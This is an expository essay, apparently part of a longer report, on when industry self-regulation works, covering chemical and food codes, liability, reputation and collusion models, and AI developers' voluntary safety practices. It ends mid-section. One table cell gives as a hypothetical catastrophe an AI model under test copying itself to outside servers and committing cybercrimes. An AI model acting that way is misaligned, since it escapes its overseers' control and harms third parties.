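# When industry self-regulation works, and which AI safety practices companies have a commercial reason to keep

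## What self-regulation is, and what it means for safety to pay

Self-regulation means rules that a firm or an industry sets and enforces for itself without being legally required to. Companies have set such rules for eggs, toys, chemicals, advertising and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Whether outsiders can rely on these rules depends heavily on who suffers when a safety measure is missing. A chemical plant protects its own equipment when it prevents explosions, but when it pays for filters to cut its toxic emissions, it mostly protects its neighbors.

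Responsible Care, the code of conduct of the American chemical industry's trade association, asks members both to run safer plants and to pollute less, so its effects on the two can be compared. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, they report that the code reduced accidents at members' plants, though the estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest customary threshold. The code did not reduce toxic releases. They attribute the difference to costs and benefits. Preventing accidents depends largely on managers' attention, workers have their own reasons to help, and fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance bills. Cutting pollution takes capital to redesign a process or treat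 the waste, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, a firm that released less of them did not necessarily gain financially.

### Who sets the rules

The simplest form of self-regulation is one firm acting alone. A supermarket regulates itself when it tests its suppliers' spinach more often than the law requires, and it can stop at any time.

More often the word refers to an industry body. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses it in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) for groups of firms that agree to follow a common set of rules. In supervised self-regulation, a public authority approves the rules or can step in when they fail. Priest (1998) treats this as a separate model in *Five Models of Self-Regulation*. The American securities industry, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, is a familiar example that also appears in *Self-regulating industry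 behavior* (1992).

The boundaries between these forms are loose. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, uses a five-step scale. It runs from statutory systems that regulator and industry operate together to "tacit" schemes, which have no statutory backing and little explicit role for the state. Even a tacit scheme may have started because of a hint from a minister. Governments formally helped develop fewer than half of the 23 agreements that the OECD collected, but they gave informal advice on some of the others and monitored them.

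A firm that regulates itself alone can drop its rule without asking anybody. An industry body may weaken its rule to keep its members, and some firms free-ride, benefiting from the common standard's good name without meeting it. Penalties would help if the body imposed them. The Independent Press Standards Organisation, which British newspapers set up to police themselves, could fine a member up to £1 million but had never fined anyone by the time of the review by McEntaggart and colleagues.

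### Private return, social return and external harm

The private return on a safety measure is what it earns or saves for whoever pays for it. The social return is what it saves for everyone, including the payer. When a driver replaces worn brakes, his own lower chance of a crash is part of the private return, and the social return also includes the lower risk to pedestrians. A company's external harm is harm to people who are neither its owners nor its customers, much as a driver's exhaust harms people on the sidewalk.

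An aligned measure is a safety measure that returns more to the firm than it costs, so a well-run firm would adopt it without being asked. Let the measure cost the firm *c*, return *p* to the firm, and return *s* to everyone, including the firm. The firm gains when *p* > *c*, and society gains when *s* > *c*. Suppose a pressure valve costs $100,000 and prevents, on average, $300,000 of damage inside the factory and $50,000 outside it. The valve is aligned, and the neighbors benefit without paying. Now suppose a filter also costs $100,000 but saves the firm only $20,000 in complaints, while saving the neighbors $400,000 in illness. Here *p* < *c* < *s*. Self-regulation is hardest for measures like the filter, which would make society $320,000 better off but the firm $80,000 worse off.

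### How a safety measure can pay

A safety measure can pay off for a firm by lowering its operating costs, winning customers who value safety, protecting an asset, reducing liability or insurance costs, or helping it avoid a stricter law.

In the best case, a safer practice lowers a company's operating costs. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon, 2003) describes a project by Dow Chemical and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, at Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan. The project cut toxic emissions by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. In Massachusetts, a state law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but left them free to ignore the plans. Three years later, McEntaggart and colleagues report, 67 percent of surveyed companies associated carrying out their plan with savings.

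Customers can pay for safety if they know about it. British egg producers created the Lion mark after a scare over salmonella in 1998 had cut consumption. Members vaccinate their hens and submit to independent audits, and the scheme came to cover around 85 percent of British eggs. The French food-safety program Démarche Qualité also had a logo, but only other businesses recognized it, so its members could not charge shoppers a premium. Visibility may also affect which harms firms reduce. Potoski and Prakash, whose work the same review summarizes, found that firms in a voluntary environmental program cut air pollution somewhat but did not significantly cut water pollution. They suspect this is because people notice water pollution less.

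Stephen Maurer argues in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that the customers who enforce a standard are usually large corporate buyers rather than individual shoppers. He adds that industry self-governance only seems to work where the buyers are big and the suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins, because such suppliers can hardly afford to lose a large account. The buyers do not have to be unanimous, since once enough large ones insist on a standard, a supplier that serves only the remaining customers loses money.

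Safety can protect an asset that belongs to one firm, such as a reactor vessel, or one that many firms share. Fishers at Port Lincoln in Australia lowered their own catch limits and earned more, because the lobsters they left in the water kept breeding. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* presents them as a model of self-regulation. But a boat gains from holding back only if the others do too, because otherwise its rivals can catch the lobsters it leaves.

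Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others, if someone can trace the harm to the firm and the firm has the money. A main reason members joined Démarche Qualité was to avoid liability, and the prosecution and fines that came with it, if a product failed an official laboratory test. Insurance can have a similar effect before anything goes wrong, if the insurer charges careful firms less.

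Self-regulation can also pay by giving a firm a chance to influence the law. Lyon thinks corporate environmentalism is profitable mainly because of this, with cost savings and green consumers playing modest parts. Firms usually want to prevent a rule, but sometimes they want one. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and was well ahead in developing substitutes. After new evidence of the damage appeared in 1988, it volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether, and when governments tightened the ozone treaty in 1990, DuPont gained more than any other firm.

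A threatened law does not always move an industry. The British government gave pub companies a deadline to treat their tenants better, then a second chance. It saw no progress either time and brought in a statutory code in 2016. When the threat does work, the firm gains by avoiding the law, but the public is worse off if the law would have prevented more harm than the voluntary measure does. Lyon is less worried about this, at least when a whole industry acts together, because dissatisfied citizens can still press for the law. That assumes they can tell how much the voluntary effort achieved.

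### Adoption, reliability and additionality

People often confuse adoption, which is whether firms take up a safety measure, with reliability, which is whether they keep to it when its cost rises, a competitor skips it, customers lose interest or the threat of a law recedes. Research has focused on adoption. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, written by the editors of *Reality Check*, explains that their book used case studies because the existing literature mostly asked why firms join and paid less attention to the results. The Massachusetts survey does touch on reliability, since 86 percent of the companies said they would go on planning reductions even if the law no longer required it. But they were only stating an intention, and the law still bound them when they did.

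Companies may turn down a measure even when it looks profitable. After the success at Midland, the Natural Resources Defense Council approached 65 other firms with similar projects, and all of them declined. Perhaps their plants had less to save, their managers had better uses for their time, or they did not want an environmental group on the premises. An industry may also adopt an unprofitable measure because legislators are watching, then neglect it when their attention shifts.

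Firms may adopt and keep a safety measure that they would have adopted without the voluntary program that asked for it. Additionality is the part of a safety improvement that would not have happened without the program. Salzman and Weisbach (2024), in *The Additionality Double Standard*, illustrate the problem with a company that pays a landowner to plant trees to make up for its carbon dioxide emissions. If the landowner was going to plant them anyway, the payment made no difference. This is hard to prove either way, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the payment. Neither party has a reason to check, since a landowner who changes nothing can ask the lowest price, which saves the company money. Similarly, safety programs may mostly attract firms that already meet the standard, because joining costs them the least, so a long list of members is weak evidence that any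 firm has changed.

A voluntary program may add nothing if the measure it promotes is profitable, since firms already have reason to adopt it, and may fail to hold its signatories to an unprofitable measure once that measure becomes expensive. The results for environmental programs roughly fit this reasoning. According to *Motivating without Mandates*, studies that detect an effect on firms' behavior generally find a small one, and the most effective programs appear to depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation.

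The puzzle rests on three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that firms already know what pays. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran doubt this, and think the chemical code can work by correcting executives' neglect of safety, since chief executives had to sign annual safety reports and faced pressure from their peers at quarterly meetings. The second is that one firm's return does not depend on what other firms do, which is false at Port Lincoln. The third is that the private return is fixed, when a program can raise it. The Lion mark lets a careful egg producer show shoppers that his eggs are safer than a competitor's, which would have been hard without it, and gives him a reason to stay careful for as long as shoppers look for the mark.

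Sometimes the realistic alternative to a voluntary program is no program. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) recommends that policymakers consider voluntary programs where mandatory rules are politically unlikely or where regulators lack the information to enforce them.

Both conditions arguably apply to AI in the United States, where much safety practice rests on company promises, including the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Guarding a model against theft protects the developer's own property, but testing whether the model could help someone attack a power grid mostly protects other people. How far the public can rely on these promises depends on which practices protect the developer and which mostly protect others.

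### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models predict what a profit-seeking firm would do, given its costs, its liability and its rivals. They can show that firms would break a promise under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Statistical studies compare members of a program with non-members. The persistent problem with these comparisons is self-selection, because firms choose whether to join and members may have been safer, or more dangerous, from the start. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, evaluations have tended to overstate what such programs achieve because of self-selection and poor data.

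Natural experiments avoid part of this difficulty. When an outside event, such as a change in liability law, alters a firm's private return on safety for reasons unrelated to how safe the firm was, researchers can see how that return affects its behavior. Randomized trials give stronger evidence of cause and effect, because chance decides which plants get an inspector or an independent auditor. But an industry's code of conduct is harder to randomize than an inspection or audit, and McEntaggart and colleagues, who reviewed about a hundred sources on self-regulation, identified only one study with an experimental design.

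Case histories include details that averages don't, such as who pushed for a standard and what they feared. But the selection of cases can be skewed. For example, the OECD's study of 23 cases leaves out areas where self-regulation was ineffective. Most of the cases it does include had no independent evaluation.

The direct evidence on AI companies is newer and more limited. Scorecards compare what developers promised with what they have made public, so they measure disclosure better than they measure safety. Figures on what particular practices cost and return can show which ones are currently aligned with commercial interests, though prices and competitors change. The companies' conduct in 2026, when safety was costly, is the closest thing to a test of reliability, but it covers few companies and has no comparison group.

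## Economic models of a single firm deciding how much safety to buy

In the simplest economic models of safety, a firm buys a safety measure if it costs less than the losses the firm expects it to prevent. The firm counts only the losses it would bear itself. These models leave out competition from other firms.

### The firm's calculation and society's

Suppose a measure lowers the yearly probability of an accident by *d*, and an accident would cost the firm *F* and everyone else *E*. The private return is *d* × *F*, and the social return is *d* × (*F* + *E*). The firm buys the measure only if it costs less than the private return, although it would benefit society at any cost below the social return.

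A safety measure might cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly risk of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An accident would cost the firm $100 million in ruined equipment and lost sales, and it would cost other people $900 million. The private return on the measure is 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million a year, so the firm declines to buy it. The social return is 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Declining saves the firm a net $1 million a year but adds $9 million a year to other people's expected losses.

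A liability rule can change the firm's decision without making it pay for all the harm. If the firm must pay a share *k* of other people's losses, its private return rises to 1 percent of ($100 million + *k* × $900 million), which reaches $2 million when *k* is one-ninth, or about 11 percent. The law might set that share directly by capping damages. The firm would also pay the same amount on average if victims were entitled to full compensation but could prove who harmed them in only one case out of nine.

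But 11 percent is enough only because this measure is cheap relative to the harm it prevents. If it cost $9 million a year, it would still be worth buying for society as a whole, but the firm would buy it only if it had to bear 89 percent of other people's losses. A weak liability rule therefore gets firms to buy only the measures that prevent much more harm than they cost. To get firms to buy every measure worth buying, the rule has to make them pay for nearly all the harm. The threshold also depends on the firm's estimate of the risk. If its managers think the risk is half what it really is, they will expect the $2 million measure to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and they won't buy it until the firm has to pay a third of other people's losses.

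### Firms with too little to lose

If the firm is worth only $150 million, an accident can't cost its owners more than that, whatever a court awards. The measure can then return at most $1.5 million a year to them, so they decline it again. Such a firm is called judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the accidents it causes however careful it was, this firm would have to be worth at least $200 million for the measure to pay for itself.

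*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the general theory. A firm can spend any amount *x* on care, and each extra dollar lowers the accident probability π(*x*) by less than the dollar before. The socially optimal *x* minimizes *x* + π(*x*) × *L*, where *L* is the harm to victims. At that point, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* instead minimizes *x* + π(*x*) × *A*, so it spends less on care, and with few enough assets it spends nothing.

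The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that took proper care owes no damages if an accident happens. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely. If the $150 million firm skips the measure, it has a 2 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $3 million. If it buys the measure under a negligence rule, it pays $2 million and still has a 1 percent chance of losing its own $100 million. The total expected cost is also $3 million, so the firm is indifferent between the two. A firm worth $160 million would buy the measure under negligence but not under strict liability, and a firm worth $120 million wouldn't buy it under either. But a negligence rule works only if the court knows that the measure existed and that a careful firm would have bought it, which may be hard to establish for a new technology.

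Having too little to lose can also lead a firm into a business it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage only because it can't lose more than its $100 million. The $150 million firm could be in the same position if it earns, say, $8 million a year before paying for safety or accidents. Even with the measure, its operations cost society $12 million a year, $2 million for the measure and $10 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the owners skip the measure, expect to lose $3 million a year to accidents, and stay open. A negligence rule doesn't solve this, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing for the harm it still does.

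A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If he insured against the full amount, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would never have to bear without insurance.

The law can make insurance compulsory, but whether this helps depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes. Suppose the $150 million firm must insure the whole $900 million at a fair price. Its premium is $18 million a year without the measure and $9 million with it, so the firm buys the measure. It would also lose money at those premiums and close, which is the right result for a business that does more harm than good. But if the insurer can't tell whether the firm has the measure, the premium is the same either way, and the firm doesn't buy it. In Shavell's model, a fully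 insured party takes no care if its insurer can't observe its care. He thinks insurers can check for safety devices more easily than they can check how well a utility trains its operators.

A law could instead require firms to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement may keep out firms that ought to operate. A chemical plant with expected accident losses of $100,000 might be well worth running even if its owner doesn't have the millions that the worst accident would cost.

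Trout (2025) collects some complications of the theory in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and argues for compulsory insurance against some AI catastrophes. The company didn't fund the paper, but it would presumably benefit from such a law.

When a firm close to bankruptcy pays for care, it uses money that its victims would otherwise have collected, so care costs the firm slightly less than its price. This hardly matters when accidents are rare. In the example, the saving is 1 percent of $2 million, or $20,000.

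The loss of future profits could matter more. Evans and Gilpatric, two economists whose model Trout describes, point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose these profits as well as its current assets. If the $150 million were only current assets, and bankruptcy would also wipe out $60 million of future profits, the owners would have $210 million at stake and would buy the measure. But the wish to survive can also reduce safety. A firm that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident will be reluctant to spend cash on care, and may take even less care than its low assets would predict. The prospect of a government bailout also reduces care, since the owners then expect to lose less.

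Trout reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that judgment-proof firms take less care. He finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and suspects that the race for market share and the neglect of rare risks distort their decisions more. That seems right for most accidents, but a large enough catastrophe would make any company judgment-proof, because the damages would exceed what it could pay.

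### Accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt bystanders

So far *E* has covered everyone outside the firm as one group. Trout divides accidents by whether they hurt customers or third parties, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. He counts accidents above $100 million as large.

| | Hurts customers | Hurts third parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A power tool without a safety feature injures its user. A chatbot's bad advice does its user minor harm. | A waste facility regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. An AI model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work. |
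| **Large and rare** | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. An AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down the customer's core platform. | An oil rig causes a major spill. An AI model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. |

Markets do more to prevent the accidents in the first column because the victims are also the firm's customers. Suppose a power tool has one chance in a thousand of causing a $5,000 injury, and a $3 guard would prevent it. Buyers who know this will pay up to $5 more for a tool with the guard, so the manufacturer adds it even if no court would hold the company liable. In the model, informed customers move their own share of *E* into *F*. Someone who lives next to a leaking waste facility has no purchase to withhold, so their losses stay in *E* unless the law intervenes.

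This fits Trout's report that stricter liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, since the market may already give firms enough reason to make their products safe. But the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further firms' care tends to fall below the efficient level. Where products are close substitutes, firms may instead provide too much safety, competing for each other's customers with features that cost more than they are worth.

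Firms also have less incentive to prevent large, rare accidents than small, frequent ones. Small, frequent accidents leave a record that customers and managers can learn from, and most firms can afford to pay for each one. When accidents are large and rare, there is almost no record until it is too late, and the damages may exceed what the firm owns. The incentives are therefore weakest in the bottom right cell, where the victims aren't customers, the firm may be unable to pay, and its managers have probably never seen such an accident. The $2 million measure belongs in this cell too. Trout concludes that this is where insurers have the most room to improve safety. His account of the weak incentives can be right even if his remedy is not, since the remedy depends on insurers being able to judge risks that have no claims history.

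Trout's table covers only accidents, since people can't insure themselves against their own deliberate wrongdoing. If a stranger uses an AI model to attack a power grid, the attack isn't an accident for the attacker, but the developer's incentives look much like those in the right-hand column, because most of the people who lose power have never bought anything from the developer.

### When a good reputation is worth keeping

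Customers can't reward safety they never find out about. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assumed that buyers can't check quality before they buy, but that if the firm cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and never trust it again.

Even under these favorable conditions, a firm that sells at cost will cheat, because it makes no profit on its customers and so loses nothing when they leave. It keeps its promise only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to protection money.

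Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar conclusion. The working-paper version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a simple formula:

price = cost of the good product + *r* × (cost of the good product − cost of the worst product the firm could sell in its place)

Suppose a safe heater costs $100 to make, a dangerous one that looks the same costs $60, and the interest rate per period, *r*, is 10 percent. The safe heater has to sell for at least $104. At that price, a firm that passes off the dangerous heater as safe makes $44 once and then goes out of business. An honest firm makes $4 now and $4 in every later period, which is also worth $44 today.

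In Shapiro's model, a $4 premium is enough to deter a firm from cheating only when buyers find out quickly. If they take five periods to learn the truth, the premium has to be $24, and if they take twenty, it has to be $229. If they have a one in ten chance of noticing in any period, it has to be $40. If they never find out, no premium is large enough, because a firm that cheats collects it too. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of something buyers may struggle to detect even after purchase.

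This problem is worse when accidents are rare. A plant with a 1 percent yearly risk has an 82 percent chance of going twenty years without an accident, and a plant with a 2 percent risk has a 67 percent chance. A customer who judged the two by their records would often see no difference, although one is twice as dangerous. So a reputation for preventing disasters has to rest on other evidence, such as an audit by an outsider whom buyers trust, as with the Lion mark on British eggs.

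Reputation can also fail when a firm has no future sales to protect. If everybody knows when a firm will close, buyers expect it to cheat in its last period and will then pay only for the minimum quality. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so buyers can't trust its promise of higher quality even now. Klein and Leffler note that this requires buyers to know a date by which the firm will be gone. If they know only that it won't last forever, a price premium can still deter cheating. A firm that expects to grow needs a smaller premium than one that doesn't, because it has more future sales to lose.

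Firms can spend money they can't get back to show that they have something to lose. If a store installs an expensive sign, or a luxurious carpet cut to fit its floor, it loses most of that investment when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler treat such spending as collateral. Advertising can play the same role even if it contains no information about the product, since it suggests that the firm expects to earn the money back.

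The law can make a reputation for safety cheaper to maintain. If a minimum standard banned the most dangerous heaters, and the worst legal one cost $80 to make, a firm that cheated would save only $20 per heater and the premium would fall from $4 to $2. Buyers of safe heaters would pay less, but those who preferred the cheapest heater could no longer buy it.

But all of this protects customers. A customer burned by his heater has a reason to switch brands, but a chemical plant can poison its neighbors and still sell its customers good chemicals. Reputation helps the neighbors only if buyers care about them or fear embarrassment.

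### The Porter hypothesis and the missing $10 bill

The models so far assume that a firm already knows which measures would save it money. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, rejected that assumption for pollution and argued that properly crafted environmental standards can trigger innovations that offset the cost of complying. The reasoning, as *When and Why Does It Pay To Be Green?* summarizes it, is that polluting firms often waste materials or energy, so a rule that forces them to pollute less may also push them to waste less. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) traces similar arguments back to the 1800s but credits Porter with bringing them into mainstream debate.

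If the hypothesis is right, some measures that look unprofitable are in fact profitable, and firms need a push to discover this. Porter and van der Linde themselves describe the standard economic reason for doubt, which is that a firm would already have taken any easy savings, just as somebody would already have picked up a $10 bill lying on the ground. They answered that this picture of firms that have already optimized everything is increasingly obsolete.

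Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) defended the standard view in *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They used economic theory and data on pollution control costs to argue that such savings are special cases and minuscule compared with what firms spend. *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the Wilson Quarterly's account of the exchange, reports that Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992 and that the estimated savings were less than $2 billion, or under two cents per dollar spent.

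This is strong evidence that environmental rules don't usually pay for themselves, but weaker evidence that none do. The figure is an average over every kind of pollution control, so a few measures could still be very profitable. It may also miss savings from redesigning a whole process, because accountants would have trouble assigning those to pollution control. Still, for the average measure to break even, the savings would have to be about fifty times larger than the estimate, and it is hard to believe that the accountants missed that much.

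Defenders of the hypothesis can instead explain why a profitable measure might go unused. One explanation is inattention, since managers have limited time and may never get to a small saving on the waste bill. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran gave this kind of explanation for how the chemical industry's code reduced accidents.

Inattention may be worst for rare disasters. Trout describes research in which people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly exaggerate them, and judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. Studies of managers find these biases inside firms too, although older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle such risks better. A manager who rounds a 2 percent risk down to zero will see no return on a measure that cuts it to 1 percent, even if the firm's liability rises.

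The other explanation is split incentives, where the person who would pay for the measure isn't the one who would benefit. If a new valve costs $1 million and saves $300,000 a year for ten years, the company gains $2 million, ignoring interest. But a plant manager who expects to move on in three years sees only $900,000 of savings against the $1 million cost. If the savings appear in the insurance budget at headquarters, his plant's budget gets none of them. Some of the 65 firms that turned down projects like the one at Dow's Midland plant may have been run by managers in his position.

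Short tenures matter even more when the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Trout quotes the scholar John Downer, who argues that managers hold their posts for a few years and answer for quarterly earnings, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Suppose the manager in the first example stays for four years. The $2 million measure would lower the chance of an accident in that time from about 8 percent to about 4 percent. Buying it would certainly reduce the profit he reports over those years by $8 million, and he would probably never know whether it had prevented an accident.

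The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers overlook a saving, an inspector, a consultant or a voluntary program can point it out, and they should keep the measure once they see that it pays. Randomized trials can test how often this happens. If incentives are split, the manager may already know about the saving, and pointing it out won't help until the company changes his budget or bonus. Neither remedy is enough for a measure like the $2 million one. Even a perfectly attentive firm whose managers shared fully in its profits would turn it down, because nine-tenths of the benefit goes to other people.

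## Economic models of rivals bound by a common standard

A firm's return on safety can depend on how safe its rivals are. In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Shares fell at Union Carbide and at other chemical companies unconnected to the plant. Rivals in this position can agree on a common standard, as the American chemical industry did with Responsible Care, but each then has a reason to leave the work of meeting it to the others.

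### Shared reputation and free-riding

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a fishery that nobody owns. Firms share a reputation when outsiders can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones. Activists may then target the largest and most visible firm, and legislators may regulate the whole industry. A careful firm could publish its own record, but the figures mean little without its competitors' figures to compare them with, and they give activists more to criticize. Trout expects AI developers to share a reputation in this way, so that one accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident, would hurt all of them.

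Suppose an industry has ten firms of equal size. Each can spend $1 million a year on safety, which improves the industry's reputation and raises the industry's total profits by $3 million. A firm that spends the money gets back only a tenth of that, or $300,000, so no firm spends it. If all ten did, each would pay $1 million and receive $3 million. But a firm with 40 percent of the industry's sales would get back $1.2 million, and would spend the money even if nobody else did. This fits Lenox's observation that the firms sustaining Responsible Care were large ones with most of their business in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, while the firms that stayed out and did nothing tended to be small or only partly in chemicals.

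Free-riding doesn't necessarily destroy a standard. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms, each of which emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. Cutting *x* units costs a firm *x*² dollars. The government wants to bring total emissions down from 20 units to 16, and will tax every unit at $4 if the firms don't do this themselves. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units and have $64 left, after spending $4 on the cut and $32 on the tax. If one firm refuses to cut anything, the other can still meet the target alone by cutting 4 units for $16. It does so because that leaves it with $84 instead of $64, and its rival keeps the full $100.

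The industry meets its target at a total cost of $16, but the two firms could have shared the work for $8. The result depends on a government that is certain to impose the tax and can measure whether the firms have met the target. Accident risk is much harder to add up than emissions, so a firm that does the whole industry's safety work may not be able to prove that the industry has done enough.

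Careless firms can do more damage by joining a self-regulation program than by staying out. Lenox notes that a company on trial can point to its membership as evidence of due diligence, and this is worth most to the companies most likely to be sued. If nobody checks what members do, those companies get this protection without complying. Suppose membership is worth $2 million a year when every member complies, and proportionately less when only some do, and complying costs $1 million. In a program with twenty members, one that stops complying saves $1 million and lowers the value of its membership by only $100,000. If all the members stop complying for this reason, membership becomes worthless, and a careful firm may do better outside, where nobody will confuse it with the others.

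Lenox's remedy is to inspect members and expel those that don't comply. Responsible Care let members monitor themselves for its first decade and had no history of expelling anyone. Lenox reports that the more polluting firms tended to join it.

### The condition for keeping a promise

Game theorists have long argued that rivals follow a common rule only if they can credibly punish whoever breaks it. Lenox writes that lobstermen in some New England fishing communities cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. A trade association can't destroy its members' property, so its main threat is that the agreement will end.

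A simple repeated game shows when that threat is enough. Let *c* be a firm's yearly profit when everyone complies, *d* its profit in a year when it cheats, and *p* its yearly profit after the agreement has collapsed. Let *q* be the chance that the others detect cheating within the year, and δ (delta) the weight the firm puts on next year's profit compared with this year's. A firm that cheats for a year gains *d* − *c*. With probability *q*, it is found out and loses *c* − *p* in every later year, a loss worth (*c* − *p*) × δ/(1 − δ) today. It therefore complies if

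δ*q*(*c* − *p*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*d* − *c*)

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year when everyone complies, $14 million when it cheats, and $6 million after the standard collapses. If cheating is certain to be detected, the firm complies as long as its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5, which even a very impatient firm would meet. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, δ must be at least 0.8, which corresponds to a yearly interest rate of no more than 25 percent, and most established companies are more patient than that.

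A common standard is harder to sustain when the firm that gets ahead takes most of the market. If cheating brings in $30 million instead of $14 million, δ has to be at least 0.83 when detection is certain and 0.95 when the chance of detection is 25 percent. A δ of 0.95 means the firm can't discount the future by more than about 5 percent a year, and many companies expect a higher return than that on their investments.

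The value of δ also falls if next year's market may not exist. A firm that discounts the future at 10 percent has a δ of about 0.91. If there is also a one in five chance that one company will have won the market for good by next year, the firm's δ falls to about 0.73, and it would cheat even for the smaller prize unless detection were fairly likely.

Outside auditors can help by raising *q*. Expulsion helps only if the expelled firm loses something by it. A firm that can leave the program, skip the safety work and still benefit from the industry's good reputation never drops to *p*.

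The model's weakest assumption is that the other firms will abandon the agreement when they catch one cheating. Doing so cuts their own profits from $10 million to $6 million, so they may prefer to forgive the offender or persuade themselves that it made an honest mistake. A firm that expects this has less to fear from cheating than the formula implies.

### The threat of regulation

The punishment can also come from outside the industry. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model firms that restrain themselves so that citizens won't find it worth the trouble to campaign for a law. In the simplest case, an industry accepts a voluntary measure if it costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by the reduction in the law's chance of passing. If a law would cost an industry $100 million and a voluntary program lowers its chance of passing from 60 percent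 to 20 percent, the program is worth up to $40 million to the industry. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms cut toxic releases more where the threat of a law was greater.

But $40 million is the most the industry would pay. If a $10 million program calms the legislators just as well, the industry will spend $10 million, even if the law would have prevented far more harm. Legislators respond to what they can see, so the industry has a reason to choose visible measures over effective ones.

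Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, calculate how much an industry must voluntarily cut pollution to prevent a campaign for legislation. In their model, cutting pollution by *z* costs the industry *z*², and the law, if it passes, requires the socially best cut, which is 0.5. An environmental group has to pay for a campaign before a bill can go to a vote. The industry can prevent the campaign by volunteering a cut of at least 0.5 − *k*/*h*, where *k* is the cost of the campaign and *h* is the chance that the bill passes. The smallest cut that works is therefore always less than the law would require, and it gets smaller as campaigning gets more expensive.

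A stronger threat can also lead to less self-regulation. Suppose the campaign costs 0.05:

| Chance that the bill passes | Cut needed to prevent the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of facing the bill | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Volunteers a cut of 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Volunteers nothing |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Volunteers a cut of 0.44 |

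When the bill is unlikely to pass, a small voluntary cut is enough to discourage the group. When the bill is almost certain to pass, the industry would rather make nearly the whole cut voluntarily than face the bill. In between, discouraging the group is expensive and the industry has a fair chance of winning the vote, so it lets the vote go ahead.

The voluntary cut can still be good for the public. At a 15 percent chance of passing, the bill would produce an average cut of only 0.075, less than half of what the industry volunteers. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a legislature that polluters can lobby. He finds that voluntary agreements never reach the socially best outcome but can do better than the law such a legislature would write. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental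 Agreements*, is less hopeful about government programs that offer firms publicity and modest technical help. He argues that governments may turn to these weak programs when political opposition rules out an environmental tax.

Lyon and Maxwell's model assumes that the voluntary cut can't be reversed, which is its weakest assumption for anyone who has to rely on such a standard. A factory that has installed new equipment will probably go on using it, but a company can quickly withdraw a promise to test its products. If the measure can be undone, the industry can wait until the campaigners stop and then undo it, so the campaigners have to be ready to start again.

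### Large customers as enforcers

Customers can enforce a standard without the industry's consent. In The Regulatory Review, Stephen Maurer gives three conditions for this: big customers, suppliers with high fixed costs, and thin profit margins.

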